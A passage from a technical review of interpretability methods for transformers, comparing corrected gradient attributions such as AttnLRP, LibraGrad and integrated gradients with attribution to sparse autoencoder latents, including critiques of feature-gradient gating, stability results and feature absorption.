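Here z_i is the score for position i before the softmax, s_i is the attention weight, and R′_i is the relevance that arrives at that weight. This is gradient × input applied to the softmax alone, so it doesn't solve saturation. When one weight is close to 1 and receives nearly all the relevance, the two terms in the bracket almost cancel.

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on LLaMA 2 7B by replacing input tokens in order of importance, first from most to least important and then in reverse. They measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's confidence. On next-word prediction for Wikipedia text, the area was 0.18 for gradient × input, 7.85 with the rules from *XAI for Transformers* and 10.93 for AttnLRP. In a question-answering test with Mixtral 8x7B, the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP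 and 50% with the older rules. With Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. Mixtral also has gated MLPs and a softmax that assigns tokens to specialised sub-networks, so the attention rules may explain only part of its larger gain.

*Revisiting LRP* points out that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in the sequence. They therefore violate conservation and lose the relevance that belongs to a token's position.

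LibraGrad derives similar rules from a completeness condition, which requires the contributions of the inputs and of all the constants the network adds to sum to the output. ReLU networks with ordinary linear layers satisfy this condition, but transformers don't. For a product of two factors, Mehri and colleagues multiply the gradient through one factor by a and through the other by b, with a + b = 1. Setting both to ½ gives the half rule, and setting one to 0 holds that factor constant. They use the half rule when both factors satisfy the condition on their own, and otherwise hold constant the factor that doesn't.

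Mehri and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by occluding the highest-scoring parts of each image first and scoring each method by how far accuracy fell. Averaged over seven vision transformers, the score of gradient × input rose from 30.7 to 45.1. The score of FullGrad+, which also adds up scores from intermediate layers and constants, rose from 40.6 to 64.2. Occlusion in random order scored 25.4.

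They also removed the corrections one at a time in one of the models, EVA2-S.

| Corrections applied | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 71.7 |
| All except activation functions | 71.6 |
| All except gated MLPs | 67.0 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except attention and normalisation | 61.2 |
| All except normalisation | 49.9 |
| None | 48.0 |

The correction for normalisation matters most, which fits the result that normalisation's gradient × input is nearly zero. The corrections also depend on one another, since omitting only the normalisation correction was worse than omitting both the normalisation and attention corrections.

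After splitting the gradient, DAVE averages the remaining part over 50 copies of the image with small rotations and added noise, to suppress grid-like artefacts caused by vision transformers cutting images into patches. In a test of whether the highest score falls on the right object, it reached 65.8% on DeiT III, compared with 30.0% for gradient × input and 53.8% for the best earlier method. On ViT-B, its lead over the best earlier method was only 1.8 percentage points. The test measures whether a method finds the object, but the model may have relied on something else. The gradient split carries over to language models, but rotation has no obvious counterpart in text.

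Relevance patching, AttnLRP, LibraGrad and DAVE mainly address non-linearity. They remove one kind of mixing by treating the normalization divisor as a constant, so each feature's score no longer depends on how the other features would change the vector's length. But they don't separate the features themselves or the information from different tokens.

### Redundant features

Two features can each be enough to produce an output. Let y = min(1, f_1 + f_2), where both features have strength 1. The sum is 2, so y = 1, and both gradients are 0 because small changes to either feature don't affect y. Deleting either feature also changes nothing, since the sum is still 1, but deleting both reduces y to 0.

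Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero raises both features together from 0 to 1. Each gradient is 1 over the first half of the path, where the sum is below 1, and 0 over the second half, so each feature scores 0.5.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in y after deleting only this feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
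| Switching on feature 1, then feature 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Deleting either feature alone has an effect of 0, but deleting both has an effect of 1, so no two scores can match the single deletions and also add up to the joint effect. The gradient matches only the single deletions, and integrated gradients matches only the joint deletion. A full description needs a third number for the interaction between the features.

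The last row shows the effect of a different path. The choice of baseline also affects the scores. If the baseline gives each feature a strength of 0.5, y is already 1 at that point, and both features score 0. Both results are calculated correctly, and they differ because the features are being compared with different baselines.

The same applies to an example that *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* gives of integrated gradients failing. The function is ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 2), the baseline is (−1, −1) and the input is (0, 0). The function is 0 along the whole path, so both scores are 0, although raising x_1 to 2.1 would produce an output of 0.1. The scores correctly account for the difference in output between the input and the baseline, which is zero, but they don't measure how the output changes beyond the input.

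LRP can also divide the credit between redundant features, but the scores depend on how the network computes the function. If the network applies min(1, s) to the sum s, a rule that passes all the relevance back to s gives each feature 0.5. If the network instead computes this function as 1 − ReLU(1 − s), the ReLU outputs 0, the constant 1 gets all the credit, and both features score 0. Integrated gradients gives the same scores in both cases.

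Integrated gradients performs unevenly on real models. In the Wikipedia test on LLaMA 2 7B, Achtibat and colleagues measured 4.05 for it and 0.18 for gradient × input. But on question answering with Flan-T5-XL, the share of cases in which the top token was part of the answer fell from 60% to 10%.

Part of the problem is the numerical error from approximating the integral with a limited number of steps. Exact integration should leave no gap between the scores and the output beyond the output at the baseline. Mehri and colleagues used 50 steps on their seven vision transformers, and the scores missed the output by 6.2 on average, not much better than the 8.3 for gradient × input.

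Relevance patching may take less compute than integrated gradients. Jafari and colleagues used both methods to find the sparse features involved in subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The resulting circuits were about equally faithful, although integrated gradients needed ten integration steps.

Integrated gradients corrects for saturation and can divide credit among redundant features, but it doesn't address mixing, because when it is applied to a residual vector, it still credits the vector as a whole.

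### Adding second derivatives

Second derivatives determine the first-order error, but using them as a correction doesn't help with the min function, which is flat around the point where both features have strength 1. All its derivatives there are 0, so no local calculation can show that deleting both features would change the output.

HETA combines second derivatives with direct measurements. For each input token i, it computes

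score_i = gate_i × (½ curvature_i + ½ KL_i)

The gate estimates how much information flows from the token to the prediction, using attention rollout and the lengths of the vectors that attention copies. The curvature term is the size of M's second derivatives with respect to the token's embedding. The KL term measures how much masking the token changes the predicted probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

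HETA's score contains no gradient, so despite its derivation, it doesn't add a second-order correction to a gradient estimate. The score is also never negative, so it can't show whether a token raised or lowered the output. To save computation, the paper estimates curvature with random vectors confined to one token's embedding. This leaves out second derivatives involving two different tokens, the ones that would reveal interactions between them.

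On one of its tests with GPT-J 6B, HETA scored 10.3, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients and 2.05 for the best competing method. The test perturbs the input according to each method's attribution scores and measures how the predictions change, which favours a method that has already masked every token and measured the effect. HETA also scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on a measure of how much attribution falls on the relevant part of the text. These figures are hard to interpret because, under the paper's definition of the measure, a method with non-negative scores can't exceed 1.

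HETA also requires a lot of computation. For Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers computed second derivatives only in the last six layers. The method addresses non-linearity and gives each input token a single score, without dividing it into features.

### Corrected scores are still totals

A corrected gradient still gives each position a single score, the total over everything in its vector. In the earlier example with x = (3, 2) and g = (2, −3), the output is linear, so there is nothing to correct. AttnLRP, relevance patching and integrated gradients from zero all give the position a score of 0, even though its two features contribute +6 and −6. A better backward pass can make each feature's score more accurate, but the feature directions have to come from a separate method. Jafari and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders in their experiment on subject–verb agreement.

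## Attribution to the latents of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a common source of feature directions, is a small separate network that researchers train on a model's vectors while keeping the model fixed. Each of its units, called latents, has a learned direction. Researchers can use the same gradient to score a whole position or each latent at that position.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

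The encoder turns a residual vector x into a long list of strengths f, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the vector:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = D f + b

Column D_k of the decoder matrix is the direction of latent k, so x̂ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant b. The autoencoder has many more latents than its input has dimensions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 latents per dimension, which would give 49,152 latents for a residual stream with 768 dimensions.

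Over many vectors collected from the model, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ f_k

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength and drives most latents to zero, and α sets the balance between the two. The directions are usually fixed at length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. The loss does not depend on the model's output, so training favours directions that rebuild the vectors with little total strength, whether or not the model uses them.

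The penalty also distorts the strengths. For example, an SAE might encode the earlier vector (3, 2) with one latent along each axis, no decoder bias and α = 0.4. For a feature of true strength a, the loss is (a − f)² + 0.4f, which is smallest at f = a − 0.2. The SAE therefore assigns strengths of 2.8 and 1.8 instead of 3 and 2, and a feature weaker than 0.2 gets a strength of zero. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* calls this systematic underestimation shrinkage, and corrects it by deciding which latents are active separately from how strong they are. A TopK SAE instead keeps the K largest strengths at each position and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active latents directly.

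### From a gradient to latent scores

To score the latents, one encodes x to get the strengths f, computes the gradient g with an ordinary backward pass, and projects it with the decoder. The projection Dᵀg has one entry per latent, D_k · g, which is the rate at which the output M changes as latent k grows stronger. The score is the product of strength and rate:

score_k = f_k (D_k · g)

The projection uses the decoder because a change in f_k can reach the model only through D_k. The encoder only determines how strongly each latent activates. One backward pass provides the gradients for all positions, so scoring tens of thousands of latents adds little more than a matrix multiplication.

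With e = x − x̂ for the reconstruction error, the position's score splits exactly into

g · x = Σ f_k (D_k · g) + g · b + g · e

For the vector (3, 2) and the gradient (2, −3), the latents' scores are 2.8 × 2 = 5.6 and 1.8 × (−3) = −5.4. The error is (0.2, 0.2) and its score is −0.2, so the total is still 0. Shrinkage has moved a small part of each feature's score into the error.

An inactive latent scores exactly zero, which is an advantage over measuring feature strengths with plain dot products. In the earlier example, the dot product gave the absent feature a strength of 3.4. The encoder's bias and ReLU can often filter out such interference.

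One can connect the SAE to the model by replacing x with x̂. The later layers then receive a slightly different vector, and g is the gradient of this altered model. If one also adds the error back, the model's output is unchanged and g is its ordinary gradient. For a pair of prompts, a latent's score is the change in its strength between them times D_k · g. The decoder's bias cancels because it is the same in both runs, but the change in the error remains.

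### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues used these scores to find circuits. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. They treated each latent at each position as a node in the model's computation, and each reconstruction error as one more node. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and leaving them out would have hidden whatever the model computed with that part of the activations.

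Their main test was subject–verb agreement. One pair of prompts is "The teacher" and "The teachers", and M is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The method estimates the patching effect of every node and keeps the nodes whose estimates exceed a threshold. It scores the connections between nodes with a similar linear estimate. Attribution patching worked well for most nodes but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps. This takes more compute in deep models, because nodes that depend on one another need separate passes.

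To measure faithfulness, they set every node outside the circuit to its average value for that position. Fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. This comparison somewhat overstates the latents' advantage, because an error node is an entire vector, which Marks and colleagues say can't be fairly compared with a single neuron. When they removed the error nodes of the residual stream, the circuits no longer came close to full performance. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less.

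The reverse test is more convincing. Removing only a few of the highest-scoring nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, even with all error nodes left in place. Doing the same with neurons required removing hundreds.

Circuits of latents can also show how information moves between positions. After "The athlete that the managers like", the verb must agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. The circuit for this sentence type contained latents that detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Other latents detect the boundary of the relative clause, and a second pathway uses them to move the subject's number to the end of the clause. A score for the final position alone would combine all of these steps. However, the researchers based this account on a circuit of 86 nodes, small enough to label by hand. Its faithfulness was only 0.21, so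 it doesn't account for most of the behaviour.

They also used scores for individual latents to change a classifier that predicted a person's profession from text. Gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data, so the classifier had learned to rely on it. On balanced data, the classifier identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. They inspected the latents in the classifier's circuit and removed those that a human judged irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Retraining the classifier after the removal raised accuracy to 93.1%. They could not have used a position score to choose what to remove, because a single word can carry information about both gender and profession.

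### Choosing latents to steer

To steer a model, researchers change the strength of selected latents and let the later layers continue from the altered vector. They often choose latents by the inputs that activate them most strongly. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) argues that a latent can be strongly active without having much effect on the output. Its method, GradSAE, multiplies each latent's strength by its gradient, averages the result over all input positions and keeps the latents with a positive average.

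They tested it with an SAE on layer 9 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The model answered questions about short passages, and they used only the questions it had answered correctly. They set the highest-ranked latents to zero at every position and counted how many answers were still exactly right.

| Latents removed | Ranked by strength alone | Ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
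| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half of the number active at the last position | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing the latents with the lowest positive scores left about 98% of the answers unchanged, but so did removing the weakest latents by strength alone. The gradient therefore helps mainly at the top of the ranking, where it identifies which strong latents matter.

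The steering results were much weaker. Shu and colleagues replaced the top latents for one question with those for a second question about the same passage, then checked whether the model answered the second question. Replacing ten latents worked in 8.0% of cases for GradSAE and 4.6% for strength alone. Replacing half of the active latents worked in 3.4% and 0.2% of cases. The researchers attribute the decline to less accurate reconstructions, which make the output incoherent. A latent that is necessary for one answer evidently isn't enough to produce it in another context.

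GradSAE uses a single score per latent for the whole prompt. If a latent raises the output at one position and lowers it at another, its effects can therefore average out to almost zero. The same cancellation affects circuits when researchers sum scores across positions.

### Gating attention with latent scores

Researchers have also applied SAEs to vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 6,600 features across all layers and used them to replace the model's own computations. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Wien, developed a method that uses latent scores to improve a heat map of the input. A shorter version, with Thomas Lukasiewicz and Bayar Menzat, appeared at the CVPR workshop *How Do Vision Models Work?* (2026).

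In a vision transformer, each image patch has its own position, and an extra position, the class token, collects the information for the prediction. Šula starts from TransMM, an attribution method that multiplies every attention weight by its gradient, keeps the positive products and averages them over the heads. TransMM then combines the resulting matrices across layers, much as attention rollout does, to calculate how much each patch contributes to the class token. It ignores the content of the residual vectors.

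Feature-gradient gating adds that content in four steps at selected layers.

1. Encode the residual vector x_t of each patch t to get its strengths f_t, and compute the latent scores f_{t,k} (D_k · g_t).
2. Add up the latent scores to get one score per patch, s_t.
3. Subtract the median score of all patches and divide by a robust measure of spread, which gives ŝ_t.
4. Turn the result into a multiplier w_t = c^tanh(κ ŝ_t), and multiply all the attention that other positions pay to patch t by w_t.

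The constant c limits the size of the correction, and κ sets how quickly the multiplier approaches that limit. With c = 10 and κ = 0.5, a patch with the median score keeps its attention unchanged, a patch one unit of spread above the median gets a multiplier of about 2.9, and all multipliers stay between 0.1 and 10. The class token always has a multiplier of 1.

The thesis tests this on three datasets. COVID-QU-Ex contains 33,920 chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, patients with other pneumonia and healthy people. Hyperkvasir contains endoscopy images, and Šula used those showing six anatomical landmarks. The third dataset was 10,000 everyday photographs from ImageNet. The medical models were fine-tuned vision transformers, and the ImageNet model was a version of CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions. Each SAE had 49,152 latents for a 768-dimensional stream.

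Three measures compare the patch scores with the effect of replacing patches with average values. Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of 20 patches and correlates their summed scores with the change in the logit. Pixel flipping replaces patches from the highest score to the lowest and measures the area under the prediction curve, where lower is better. SaCo, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient, groups the patches by score, replaces each group separately, and checks for every pair of groups whether the one with the higher score had the larger effect. It gives more weight to pairs whose scores differ more, and ranges from −1 to 1.

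| Dataset | Method | SaCo | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | TransMM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| | With gate | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| | With shuffled decoder | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Endoscopy | TransMM | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| | With gate | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
| | With shuffled decoder | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet | TransMM | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
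| | With gate | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| | With shuffled decoder | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

The gate improved all nine results, and every gain was statistically significant except the one in pixel flipping on endoscopy images. SaCo improved by 10.5% to 34.8%, faithfulness correlation by 9.7% to 43.0%, and pixel flipping by 1.8% to 10.8%. The table doesn't include other attribution methods, so it doesn't show whether the gate would beat the corrected gradients of Mehri and colleagues.

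The size of the gain depends on the settings. Šula's earlier project page, *Feature-Gradient Attribution* (2025), reports a 44.3% improvement in SaCo on the endoscopy images, compared with 30.3% in the final thesis. On validation images, gates at several layers did better than a gate at the best single layer. For ImageNet, SaCo rose by 40.0% with gates at layers 5, 6 and 10, and by 23.6% with a gate at layer 9 alone.

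The best gate strength also depends on the measure. In a validation test on ImageNet, reported in the supplement to *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, raising the limit c from 5 to 20 improved SaCo from 0.384 to 0.426 but worsened pixel flipping from 8.139 to 8.515.

Šula also tested the two halves of the score separately. A gate built from the strengths alone, Σ f_{t,k}, usually matched or slightly exceeded TransMM. A gate built from the projected gradients alone, Σ D_k · g_t, matched or scored below TransMM on most measures, although it had a higher SaCo than the full method on the endoscopy images. Šula concludes that both halves are necessary.

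The gradient-only test gives little evidence about gradients in general. Its score equals g_t · (Σ D_k), the dot product of the gradient with the sum of all 49,152 directions. That sum is the same vector for every patch and every image, and it has no particular meaning, so the poor result shows only that this arbitrary direction is a bad guide.

### The sum equals the gradient times the reconstruction

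Šula motivates the method with a patch that shows both a dog's eye and some grass. An ordinary gradient score combines the two, while an SAE can give each its own latent. But the gate uses only the sum of the latent scores, which combines them again:

s_t = Σ f_{t,k} (D_k · g_t) = g_t · Σ f_{t,k} D_k = g_t · x̂_t

The patch score is therefore the gradient times the reconstructed vector, g · x̂, where x̂ excludes the decoder's bias and the error e includes it. The workshop supplement derives this identity and compares the score with a "Direct" baseline, g · x, which needs no SAE. Any difference in performance between the two gates must come from the error term, g · e.

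The error is what the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it can overlap with any of the latents. The supplement describes the omitted term as gradients in directions orthogonal to the learned features, which can't be right in general. A dictionary of 49,152 directions will normally span all 768 dimensions, so only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them.

However, the error isn't negligible. In the layers that the thesis uses for the medical images, the SAEs explain between 90.9% and 95.7% of the variance. The unexplained variance corresponds to an error about 21% to 30% as long as a typical vector's distance from the mean. Leaving this error out could improve the scores if it is mostly noise, or harm them if the model uses it. The SAEs in the workshop version also normalise each vector before encoding it. If the decoder's output stays on the normalised scale, the difference from g · x could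 be even larger.

TransMM ignores residual vectors, and the identity shows that the gate adds something very close to gradient × activation on them. Much of the improvement in the experiments may therefore come from this addition rather than from the latents. The gate depends only on the sum of the latent scores, so any other dictionary with the same reconstruction would produce exactly the same heat map, even if none of its directions had a recognisable meaning.

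Šula tried to rule this out with a shuffled decoder, randomly reassigning the decoder's directions to the latents while leaving the strengths unchanged. Contrary to Šula's claim in the thesis, this lowers the quality of the reconstruction, because the strengths now multiply the wrong directions. Suppose three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and strengths of 3, 2 and 0. The reconstruction is (3, 2), and with the gradient (2, −3) the score is 0. If the first latent receives the second direction and the second latent receives the third, the reconstruction becomes 3 × (0, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 4.6), and the score becomes −11.4.

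So shuffling destroys both the meaning of the latents and the reconstructed vector. The real gate's advantage over the shuffled one shows that the gate needs approximately the right vector. A better control would compare the real gate with g · x and with a reconstruction from principal components whose error is as large as the SAE's. This would test whether the SAE leaves out the right part of the vector.

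The shuffled gate also raised SaCo on the endoscopy images from 0.504 to 0.567, about 40% of the real gate's improvement. Šula suggests that sparsity reduces noise. The shuffled gate may also help because it keeps the real strengths and can therefore single out patches with unusual activity. Under either explanation, part of the real gate's improvement doesn't depend on having the right directions.

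The number of active latents raises a separate problem for interpreting their scores. The thesis used TopK SAEs for the medical images, with 128 active latents per patch. The workshop version used SAEs with a penalty on the latents' total strength. On average, these had 736 to 833 active latents per patch for the endoscopy images and 1,036 to 2,281 for the X-rays, in a stream with 768 dimensions. The highest average is about three times the number of dimensions, though it is less than 5% of the dictionary.

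When there are more active latents than dimensions, the reconstructed vector can be split among them in many ways, as (3, 2) could be with three directions. The sum is the same for every split, so the heat map doesn't change, but an individual latent's score depends on which split the encoder produces.

### Stability in an Alzheimer's classifier

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, used SAEs to address a different problem. Attribution methods often disagree with one another and give different scores when the input changes slightly. Mamalakis and colleagues expected scores to become more stable as the representation became more monosemantic, meaning each unit stands for one concept.

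They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. The input was text generated from medical records, cognitive tests and other data, and the classifier was right 72.4% of the time. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on its last layer and applied six attribution methods with and without it. To carry latent scores back to the input, they used the encoder:

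Φ_j = Σ ψ_k × ∂f_k/∂u_j

where u_j is an entry of the input embedding and ψ_k is the importance of latent k. This measures how strongly the input affects the important latents, which isn't the same as its effect on the output. If ψ_k is already strength times gradient, a latent with strength 10 counts ten times as much as one with strength 1, even if a small change in either would affect the output equally.

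The main outcome was relative input stability. It compares the attribution φ(x) with the attributions for slightly altered inputs x′ that the model puts in the same class:

RIS = (‖x‖ / ‖φ(x)‖) × the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Despite the name, a high value means the scores are unstable. Relative output stability replaces the change in the input with the change in the model's output. The researchers also trained a separate network, the Transformer Explanation Optimizer, which takes the input and produces a new attribution. Its target is a weighted average of the six methods' scores. The table gives the results for the Alzheimer's group in the two-class test.

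| Method | Input stability, no SAE | Input stability, SAE | Output stability, no SAE | Output stability, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 5.61 | 5.63 | 16.93 | 16.93 |
| Learned optimiser | 5.05 | 1.62 | 16.35 | 12.93 |

With gradient × activation, the SAE made practically no difference to stability, and the scores became less concentrated on a few inputs. Mamalakis and colleagues observe that the gradient-based methods stayed near 5.6 and 16.9 with or without an SAE, and that SAEs mainly help learned attribution methods. They also report extremely small p-values for some gradient methods, but a statistically reliable difference can still be too small to matter.

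The large improvement appears only with the learned optimiser, and its training loss includes the input and output stability scores as well as sparseness. A network trained on a measure should do well on that measure. This doesn't make the SAE irrelevant, since the optimiser alone reached only 5.05. But the result shows that an SAE makes the stability target easier to meet, not that separating features makes gradient attributions stable. (The loss as printed contains the reciprocals of the stability scores, so minimising it would make the scores less stable. The formula may contain an error.)

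The benefit also varied between tests. The optimiser with an SAE scored 0.68 for Alzheimer's patients in a Latin American dataset not used in training. In the three-class test on the same dataset, it scored between 4.94 and 5.75, not far below gradient × activation with an SAE, which scored between 6.03 and 6.15. Adding a constraint meant to simplify the overall structure of the attributions raised the value in the original two-class test from 1.62 to 5.44.

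Stable attributions are also not necessarily faithful. A method that gave every patient the same scores would have a perfect RIS of 0 and explain nothing. The optimiser is especially prone to this problem because it is a separate network whose loss doesn't measure how the classifier responds when the highlighted words change. Mamalakis and colleagues also showed the highlighted text to ChatGPT-5.1, which found more clinically meaningful patterns in the versions with an SAE. This is evidence that those explanations are easier to interpret, but the classifier may not have relied on the patterns ChatGPT-5.1 found.

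### What separate latent scores add

The latents' scores at a position add up to the position's score, apart from the error and bias terms, so any gain from the SAE has to come from keeping the latents' scores separate. In the running example, the separate scores of 5.6 and −5.4 show two influences that can't be seen in the position's score of 0.

Latents can also help to diagnose a heat map. For the 100 ImageNet images with the largest improvements, Šula looked for the latent that contributed most to the change at each patch. One latent that responds to faces had negative scores in images of academic gowns, where the face doesn't define the class. Another, which responds to text and watermarks, lowered the scores of patches with copyright labels.

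The same analysis explained some failures. A latent for fur raised the scores of patches showing border collies but lowered those of patches showing a giant panda's fur. A latent for feathers and animal skin lowered the scores of patches showing vultures and bald eagles. A heat map alone would show only that the bird had become less important. It is unclear whether the model uses these textures as evidence against the class or the gradient is misleading. To find out, one would have to change the latents.

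One could also score a position by summing the absolute values of its latent scores, so that opposite effects don't cancel. For the three splits of (3, 2) discussed earlier, this gives 12, 9.6 and 6, although the vector and the gradient are the same each time. The ordinary total is the same for all three splits only because it ignores how the vector is divided. Any score that uses more than the total is only as reliable as the dictionary, and SAEs have known faults, such as absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a more general one.

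Attributing to latents also doesn't undo mixing across positions. In the prompt about France, an SAE latent for the country may have a high score at the last position, the word "is". That score correctly identifies the feature, but it doesn't show which earlier token supplied the information.

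## What sparse latents leave mixed

### Where a latent is active and what activates it

Mixing across positions can activate a latent at a position unrelated to the latent's meaning. This can mislead researchers, who usually label a latent by looking at the positions where it is most active.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied the problem in the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 by training an SAE on every layer, using 500 million image patches. One latent, which they labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. A pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the image caused this activation, but only when the image also contained a frowning face.

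Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) treats the latent's strength at one position as the output M and computes an attribution score for every input patch. The backward pass runs through the SAE's encoder and then through the transformer.

To test these scores, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original one after another, either in the order of CaFE's scores or in the order of the latent's own strength at each patch. They measured how quickly the latent became active again. CaFE's order restored the activity much faster across the layers, and slightly faster even for latents that are active right where their cause is. The comparison is a little one-sided, since a latent's strength at a patch doesn't measure that patch's influence, but people often read it that way. AttnLRP gave better results than integrated gradients, plain gradients or KernelSHAP, which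 estimates contributions from many partly masked inputs.

They also checked the first 100 latents of each layer by hand. Before layer 9, only a few latents were active away from their cause, all of them at the class token. The share grew in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22, so most of the latents they checked were active where one would expect. Many of the exceptions represented abstract or composite concepts, such as "three" or "knight in armour". The labelling was subjective and the sample small, but the trend is consistent with attention gradually mixing information.

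The same procedure should work for language models, although Han and colleagues leave this to future work. In the prompt about France, one backward pass from the logit difference gives the score of the country latent at "is". A second pass, from that latent's strength back to the embeddings, should trace the latent to "France". Every latent at every position needs its own second pass, so this is practical only for the few latents with the highest scores. The second pass also has the same weaknesses as any other attribution.

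An attribution method that holds the attention weights constant can't explain why a head attended to "France". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features.

### Splitting and absorption

The latents may not match the model's features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, examined latents that respond to a token's first letter, where the right answer is always known. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found two latents for "starts with L", one active on tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and the other on tokens that begin with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, in which a feature that has one latent in a small SAE has several more specific latents in a larger one.

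Splitting also divides the attribution between latents. If half the relevant tokens in a dataset have a capital letter, each latent's average score is about half what a single latent's would be, and both may fall below the threshold for inclusion in a circuit. Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a serious problem, because the two latents are easy to find and one can add their scores.

Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE for the same model has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short", this latent activates about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

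Chanin and colleagues then asked the model to name a token's first letter. For "short", removing the "short" latent had a far larger effect on the answer than removing any other latent. After they took the "starts with S" component out of that latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect, so the "short" latent had absorbed the general "starts with S" feature.

The sparsity penalty causes this whenever one feature implies another. Let d_1 stand for "starts with S" and d_2 for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On the token "short", the vector is x = d_1 + d_2. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with these two latents, where δ is the degree of absorption:

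latent 1: encoder d_1 − δ d_2, decoder d_1

latent 2: encoder d_2, decoder d_2 + δ d_1

The strengths on "short" are f_1 = 1 − δ and f_2 = 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ) d_1 + d_2 + δ d_1 = d_1 + d_2, which is exact for every δ from 0 to 1. But the sum of the strengths is 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at δ = 1, when latent 1 is inactive. On other words that start with S, latent 1 works normally. (This calculation lets the second decoder direction grow longer than 1. With its length fixed at 1, absorption still lowers the penalty.)

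This affects attribution. Suppose the gradient g satisfies g · d_1 = 3 and g · d_2 = 0.5, so the model relies mainly on the first letter.

| Degree of absorption | Score of "starts with S" | Score of "short" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| δ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| δ = 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The total score is correct in every row, but in the last row, the model seems to use the word "short" and ignore its first letter. In a dataset with many words that start with S, part of the score for one general feature could be spread across dozens of single-word latents. A circuit built from these latents would need many more nodes than the model has features.

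Absorption doesn't depend on superposition. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four orthogonal features. It recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one feature occurred only together with another. Some absorption remained even when that feature appeared on its own 5% of the time.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, several hundred in total, including some TopK SAEs. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so using a larger dictionary does not fix it. The measure probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the final position, so removing a latent at the word itself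 has little effect.

If the concept is known in advance, one can estimate a direction p for it from labelled examples and count only the part of each latent that lies along p. This recovers the score that absorption has moved to other latents. The sum over all latents, apart from the decoder's bias, is (x̂ · p)(g · p), which depends on the reconstructed vector x̂ but not on how the SAE divides it. The method therefore works by bypassing the dictionary, and it can't reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

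Chanin and colleagues have some hope for meta-SAEs, which decompose the directions of another SAE. One meta-SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Researchers at the AI company Goodfire propose decomposing the model's parameters instead of its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they argue that this shouldn't produce splitting, because their method requires the unneeded components to be removable in any combination.

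### Detecting a concept and controlling it

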